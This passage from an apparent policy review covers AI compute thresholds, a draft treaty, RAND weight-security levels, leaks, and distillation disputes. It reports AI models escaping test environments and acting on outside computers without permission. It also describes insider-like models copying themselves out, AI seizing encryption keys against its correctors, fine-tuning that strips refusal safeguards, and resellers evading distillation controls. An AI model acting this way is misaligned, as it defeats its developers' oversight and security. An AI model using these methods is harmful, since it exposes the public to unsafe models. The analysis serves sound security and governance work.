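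Compute thresholds can also miss developers who distill or fine-tune existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that distillation can produce comparable abilities with far less compute, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The EU's count leaves out the parent model, so a distilled model may stay below a threshold that its parent exceeded.

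Run-time compute weakens the case for counting training operations, but it may strengthen the case for counting hardware. Someone who trains a small model and then runs many copies of it, each using a lot of compute, needs a large number of chips. The cluster trigger in Executive Order 14110 would have applied to those chips whether their owner used them for training or for running models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

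Several of these gaps exist because the rule applies to one model at a time. The alternative is entity-based regulation, which imposes duties on a company because of its total computing power, research spending or revenue. This approach is closer to Direction 26, which concerned the capacities of research groups.

A company that owns 100,000 H100 chips and achieves 40% of their peak speed can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more than a hundred that each stay below 10²⁵. A rule that applies to models may cover twelve of them or none, depending on how the company divides its compute, whereas a rule that applies to the company treats it the same either way. The company rule also covers the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms.

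Judging developers by the chips they own also has weaknesses. A large weather service might own as many chips as an AI developer without building anything dangerous, and a company could avoid the test by renting chips or dividing them among subsidiaries. A small group with a stolen or distilled model would probably escape it altogether. The revenue test in California and New York is only a small step in this direction, since it applies only to developers whose training runs already qualify.

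### Do developers stop just below the limit?

Critch and Krueger warned that developers would behave like drivers near a speed limit (claim 6). If they did, unusually many models would have training compute just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and unusually few just above. To rule out coincidence, one would also need to show that this pattern was absent before the law existed, or among developers it didn't cover.

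This is hard to detect with so few models. If 30 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the tenfold range around 10²⁵, about three should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Six would look suspicious, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in fifteen. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it, and an error of a factor of two could move a model across the threshold.

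The available figures for individual models don't show developers staying just below a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are below the EU's threshold, but a developer trying to use its full allowance would have gone much closer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well over it. Hooker mentions a biological model, xTrimoPGLM, that exceeded the American threshold of 10²³ by a factor of six, and many others within a factor of ten of that threshold. That range is far too wide to suggest that anyone was aiming just below it.

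Developers also have other reasons to train smaller models. Smaller models are cheaper to run, chips may be scarce, and money may achieve more when spent on further training or on reasoning at run time. GPT-5 may be an example, since OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anyone who saw only the compute totals might mistake such a choice for an attempt to avoid a threshold.

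Developers have little incentive so far to keep training runs just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Doing so spares them some reporting but means giving up some performance, which is probably worth more to a company that spends $100 million on a run. Claim 6 is *not matched*, because there is no clear public evidence that runs bunch just below the threshold. They might well do so if crossing it became illegal.

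### A draft treaty with worldwide limits

Proposals for a global limit on training compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but practical proxy that would let governments step in early. The most complete proposal is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

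The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It has the following limits.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, approved methods only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
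| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits resemble the four bands in claim 2 more closely than any law does. They include an unregulated band, a band under outside oversight and a forbidden band, and lack only the band for the developer's own precautions. The forbidden band starts at a tenth of the EU's notification threshold.

The limit on chips is meant to make secret training too slow. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though only 18 days to reach 10²². But if algorithms improved threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could train a model equivalent to today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about ten weeks. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea,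 but they fear that ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

The MIRI draft relies on compute much more heavily than Heim and Koessler recommend. They would attach light duties to a crude measure and set stricter rules at higher thresholds, whereas the draft sets the strictest possible rule at a very low threshold. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would presumably object too, since the draft treats a training run as unacceptable based on compute alone. Scher and colleagues answer that testing comes too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. That argument is reasonable if a single mistake could be irreversible. But the draft would have serious drawbacks, some of which they list: lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and new powers that governments could abuse.

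Even so, they admit that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they call their numbers guesses. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the proposed maximum and was not prepotent, so 10²⁴ FLOP was evidently not sufficient with the methods of 2024. It is unknown whether that amount, or even less, will be sufficient with later methods. Claim 4 is therefore *not matched*. Researchers have taken the first step that Critch and Krueger proposed, in board games, but nobody has shown what a system would need to dominate humanity.

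No government has adopted the agreement, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency between countries and adding the limits in stages. The basic idea seems to have spread, since Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law also used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI". But similar measures in three places are not a shared limit, so claim 3, on a capacity beyond which no group anywhere may work without oversight, is *not matched*.

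## Security levels for model weights

A compute threshold applies when a model is trained, but anyone who copies the finished weights gets the benefit of the whole training run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million, about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

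Much of the security work since 2020 has focused on stopping people from copying model weights. The usual measure of that security is RAND's scale of five levels.

### Five grades of attacker

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might access a model's weights. The experts then judged how feasible each was for five grades of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, and each level includes all the defences of the levels below.

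| Level | Attackers | Their resources | Main defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption, access logs, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with wide access | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
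| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The attacker's budget grows a million-fold from SL1 to SL5, and the type of defence changes too. SL1 and SL2 mostly require ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. From SL3 upwards, the defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so the main task is to reduce the number of people and programs with access to the weights. At SL4, the defender relies on hardware instead of software at the critical points. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at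 SL5.

RAND's wording also weakens at the top. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. Even "likely" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer may have to withstand many attempts. Suppose an SL4 system defeats 95% of the operations it faces. RAND thinks the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations of this grade a year. If one of them aimed ten at the same developer, and each had an independent chance, all ten would fail only about 60% of the time:

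0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The 95% figure is invented, and the experts would not have agreed on a real one. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that SL3 defences would stop anybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. Nevo and colleagues therefore offered the levels as guidance rather than as a standard.

In 2024 RAND identified eight urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It thought companies could complete most of these within about a year, and noted that leading developers had not yet fully implemented them. It considered SL5 impossible at the time for a model connected to the internet. Developing the necessary technology might take five years, until about 2029, and RAND doubted that companies would do this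 without outside encouragement.

### What developers and lawmakers adopted

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards of May 2025 also included a security standard, for which Anthropic described more than 100 controls. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and data can leave the systems that hold them only at a limited rate. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and other attackers without state backing. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company and, in the same month, also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

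This exclusion distinguishes Anthropic's level 3 from RAND's similar-sounding SL3. RAND's example of an insider at SL3 is a senior member of the research team, the sort of person Anthropic excluded. Anthropic was honest in stating this limit, but Direction 28's proposal to restrict what staff can read was aimed at trusted employees too.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers directly to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. The recommendations were for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves little if a rival loses the weights of an equally capable model.

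The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to name the attackers they intend to keep out, who must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Its measures include encryption, strict limits on access, an inventory of every place that holds the weights, and protection against the model copying itself out. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one. Meta refused to sign the code, but the security duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a developer signs.

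California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The words "modification" and "internal" bring the law closer to Direction 28 than RAND's levels are, since those deal only with theft and copying. Each developer chooses its own protections. The law's reporting category for weight theft covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury, so the state may not learn of a theft until someone has used the model to hurt people.

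In mid-2026, the United States still had no official standard for developers to follow. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, called on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security standards for frontier developers.

### Which level developers have reached

As far as is publicly known, no outside body has confirmed any leading developer's position on RAND's scale. Anthropic's description of its 2025 standard suggests security near SL3, except against the most dangerous insiders, but this is the company's own account. The European Commission asked developers about their security in August 2026 and has not published the replies. In July, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* called the industry's cybersecurity lacking, though this is a journalist's judgement and not an audit.

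A developer's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same. RAND's experts scored what each grade of attacker could do in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national programme to reach the top level, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. OpenAI's findings about Astra lend some support to this warning. If an attacker with $10,000 and such a model can do what used to take $1 million, defences that met SL2 in 2024 no longer meet it. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold in a similar way, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

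### The draft standard for SL5

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people, and the group had published a first draft of a standard.

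*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) now aims for 2028 or 2029. The goal is for a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It thanks the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for their contributions, but this does not mean that either company endorses it.

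The draft's main case is a company close to fully automating AI research. At that point, a model may be worth more to the company for internal research than for selling access to its answers, so the company could give up those sales and disconnect the model from the internet. This avoids the problem that RAND considered unsolvable in 2024, but only for models used only inside the company.

The draft's design has two zones. The outer one is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers and AI systems do most of their work. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights of the most capable models. Only digitally signed code that has passed tests may run in the enclaves. Anyone moving more data out of an enclave than its slow connection permits has to carry it on encrypted physical media.

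Staff are divided into five grades of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher grade. Two people must approve critical operations on the models, and no one may be alone in the protected areas, even with the highest clearance.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company may be unable to vet its employees thoroughly enough without government help. They also acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become impractical if the sites can exchange large amounts of data only on physical media. They count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against spies should also work against such a model, but the first draft has no measures designed for it.

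RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* addresses the remaining problem of securing models that must answer requests from outside. It proposes data centres with strictly separated parts and one-way data connections, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the recommendation would not cover an ordinary chatbot with millions of users.

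### Working on a model without being able to copy it

RAND's idea for protecting weights is similar to Direction 28's second measure, which would let staff work on a system without reading all its code. Researchers need to run a model, fine-tune it and examine its internal workings, but they can do most of this without a copy of the weights. At SL3, authorised staff therefore access the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. The interface accepts a few simple kinds of request and contains as little code as possible, because the developer has to defend every extra function.

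Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since researchers who can work through a safe interface don't need riskier access.

Limits on the rate of output exploit the size of the file. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, a copy takes about 11 minutes. If the hardware lets only one megabyte per second through, it takes

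810,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 810,000 seconds, or more than nine days,

which gives a security team time to notice. Text is far smaller. At about four bytes per token and 50 tokens per second for each user, the same slow connection could serve 5,000 people at once.

A service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second, though, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the whole file in a little over an hour. The developer would then have to divide the service among many separately limited systems and watch for suspicious patterns across them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group's view for a research cluster, but less so for a mass-market product.

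Another defence, confidential computing, protects weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects them on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. The chip can also supply cryptographic proof of which program it is running, so the owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key from any program that isn't approved.

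RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later it still had gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas SL5 would require the AI chip to do this itself. Commercial designs also assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, and they cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers need to persuade manufacturers to add them well before the protection is needed.

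These measures protect the model but leave much of the knowledge behind it exposed. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. It is a small amount of information, and RAND notes that an engineer could carry it out of the company in memory. Someone with that knowledge and enough chips and data could build a similar system without stealing anything from an enclave, which is closer to what Critch and Krueger meant by reimplementation.

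RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to this problem with five "insight security levels". Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights. Limiting who knows a method also limits who can improve it or point out its dangers, so keeping insights secret may have greater drawbacks than securing weights.

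### What became of obfuscation

Obfuscation, the first measure in Direction 28, has advanced in theory but has had little effect on how developers protect models. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey that predates ARCHES, found no method that was both secure and usable. Programmers had dozens of practical methods without any security guarantee, while the methods developed by cryptographers had much stronger guarantees but no usable tools.

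The theoretical goal is indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In August 2020, two months after ARCHES, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction based on well-established mathematical assumptions. Their method is far too slow for a large neural network.

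Obfuscation, even if fast and perfect, would not stop a thief from running a stolen model, though it might stop the thief from understanding or altering it. A model that can design a weapon is dangerous without alteration. RAND's security levels are meant to prevent the theft itself. Confidential computing is closest to the original idea, because it lets a machine run a program that its operator can't read. But the secrecy depends on hardware and ends if someone extracts the weights from the chip.

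### Confirmed and alleged losses

Two leaks of weights are well established. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND writes that at least one known leak, and arguably two, involved one of the most capable models of its time. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. The developers had given the weights to outsiders, so even the best-guarded data centre would not have prevented the leaks.

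In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he took concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, so the case is about the means of building models more than any finished model.

Other cases are based on press reports or accusations. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. American security agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026),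 but distillation imitates a model's abilities without taking its weights.

No government or criminal group has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learned of the vast majority of the top-grade state operations they knew about. On the risk of a system achieving its own deployment, Transformer reported that AI systems have since left their test environments and acted on outside computers without permission, although they are not known to have taken their own weights with them.

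### How far the levels fit Direction 28

Claim 10, that powerful systems get out against their developers' wishes, is *matched*. The claim covers accident, theft, force and the system's own actions, and one well-documented route is enough to match it. The leaks alone would make the match doubtful, because the leaked models were among the best of their day but not capable of catastrophe. The escapes from test environments involved much more dangerous models, though OpenAI could still shut them down because the weights apparently stayed on its own machines.

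Claim 8, that staff can experiment and make changes without read access to the whole, is *partly matched*. RAND and the SL5 Task Force describe such an arrangement in detail, and Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights. But that approval still gives someone access, and no developer has publicly shown that its researchers generally work through interfaces that can't reveal the weights. The claim also concerned source code, which these measures mostly leave open to employees.

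Claim 7 was partly about obfuscation, and nothing here suggests that developers obfuscate powerful models before sharing them. It was also about whether people turn public models into dangerous ones, which depends on what happens after release.

Claim 11 was the warning that an AI system might use protective techniques against the people trying to correct it. No such case is on public record, so the claim is *not matched*, but some of the new defences show how it could happen. At SL5, RAND recommends encryption keys that nobody can recover by another route. This prevents spies from bypassing the encryption, but it would also prevent developers from doing so if an AI system ever gained control of the keys.

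The levels address the passage in ARCHES on unauthorised release much better than Direction 28. A developer at SL5 could keep its own model from nearly everyone, which would also prevent outsiders from altering it, but could not stop a competitor from building an equivalent. RAND also excludes models that a developer has already released, because guarding a particular copy is pointless once anyone can download the weights.

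## Altering open models and copying closed ones

Many developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model into something its developer never intended. Customers reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, so outsiders can't alter it this way, but a rival can train its own model on the closed model's answers. Neither method requires a break-in, and both can lead to the unsafe reimplementation that Critch and Krueger wanted to prevent.

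### Releasing the weights

Critch and Krueger advised developers to obfuscate a system before sharing it if people could modify it or scale it up into a public danger. Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, have instead published the weights of capable models in a form that anyone can run and retrain. The research institute Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 as subject to limits on use, but these are licence terms that people can ignore.

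Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open models in a letter published with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. He argued that they would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that closing models would not stop China from getting them, since the weights fit on a portable drive and China is good at espionage. That month, in a report required by Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

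*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists more practical benefits. Users can run an open model privately, so their data never reaches the provider. They can adapt it to their own tasks, they pay only for computing, and the provider can't change or withdraw it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. But the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, fix a faulty safeguard or recall released copies.

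The benefits and dangers of open models both come from the developer giving up control. Obfuscation strong enough to prevent harmful changes would also prevent most of the useful ones, so a developer who wanted that much protection might as well keep the model closed.

Some developers have become more cautious by holding back their models' weights. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the companies' own interfaces. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards, though two weeks is a short time to prepare for a release that can't be undone.

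### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The main safeguard in most open models is training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can remove this safeguard with far less compute than the EU's threshold for modified models, and people regularly publish versions that no longer refuse. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

One approach is to train the model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their program repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for a harmful purpose and measures how much dangerous ability it regains. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

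H(A(θ)) + λ × L(θ),

where A(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, H for the harmful ability they then have, L for the original model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ for the importance of ordinary performance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat this method and a similar one, and warned that tests easily make such safeguards look more durable than they are. Training against simulated attacks gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody simulated.

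*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a different approach, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Before training, they searched the text for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

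The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The result is impressive, but the attack was still cheap:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about nine hours. The result is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with a million dollars could do. However, such an attacker would also have to collect the dangerous text, which may be harder than renting chips.

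The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public. It probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

The leading open models have much weaker protection than this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open models it had tested, but noted that people who run a model themselves can get round its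 safeguards. Critch and Krueger worried about people who make a safe system dangerous, but a malicious user may not have to change some current models at all.

### Distillation step by step

Distillation needs only a model's answers. It usually has four steps.

1. The developer of the weaker model, the "student", prepares a large set of prompts that exercise the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
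3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code they contain or checking the arithmetic.
4. It fine-tunes the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, while one assigned 90% adds only 0.1. Training reduces this sum, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

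A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or to invent tasks for the student to practise on. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

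### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, just after the low cost of DeepSeek's R1 model had shocked the industry. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish figures. In September, DeepSeek's researchers replied in the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, which contain a lot of text written by other companies' AI.

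OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the company described DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said Chinese developers were using intermediaries to get round its access restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, gives figures for three companies.

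| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools by agents |

The three labs allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging some 670 exchanges each. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the activity lasted weeks to months. Over one to three months, the average account would have made only 7 to 22 requests a day, which would not look unusual for a paying programmer. The activity was suspicious because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

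Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on almost 500 times as much text, so distillation on this scale can't replace the main training run. But it could contribute a lot to the fine-tuning that follows, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to fine-tune its own small models.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

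Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. None of the three companies had replied to Fox News when it published its story. Klein called the gains to the Chinese models "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Anthropic competes with these companies. It has also long supported export controls on AI chips, and it presents the campaigns as evidence that such controls are needed. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't make its account wrong.

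The US government has since made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic accused. The agencies say the six extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is "the core" of their strategy. The published figures don't show how much China's AI industry as a whole owes to distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. China rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as an excuse to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

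Critics of the American companies point out that the companies trained their models on other people's work without permission. American companies may also be copying Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 is an unrestricted open-weight model, so Thinking Machines would not have needed fake accounts to use it.

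For Direction 28, the safety of the copy matters more than ownership. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a developer who wants to copy a skill will probably discard the original's refusals along with other answers that don't help teach it.

### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models this way, and it doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The buyers get around these restrictions through resellers, who spread requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

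Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and groups of accounts acting together, and it shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It has tightened identity checks for the account types that resellers abused most, such as those for education and security research. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, because clear and correct answers are useful both to customers and for training a student model. Hiding a model's reasoning is easier, and OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since 2024. But this makes it harder for customers to see how a model reached its answer.

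Even a perfect system for blocking fake accounts wouldn't stop all distillation, because foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. The American companies have agreed to work together against distillation, and the agencies' advisory recommends protective measures but doesn't require them.

### How long a lead lasts

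Critch and Krueger expected rivals to want to reproduce a powerful AI system soon after it appeared, but they did not predict that rivals would actually do so. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones shows how quickly replication follows.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
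| AISI's short cyber tasks, two models of 2026 | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's general index combines many benchmarks. To measure the lag, Epoch takes the best open model on each day of the period and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). On raw scores, it was about five months behind. Epoch's usual test allows for statistical error, so it tends to give shorter lags. If the test required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

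The true gap may be larger. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that don't always achieve the models' best performance.

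For the cyber comparison, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks, and they have no active defenders. In similar tests in 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

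The gap can widen again. AISI and CAISI jointly tested a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

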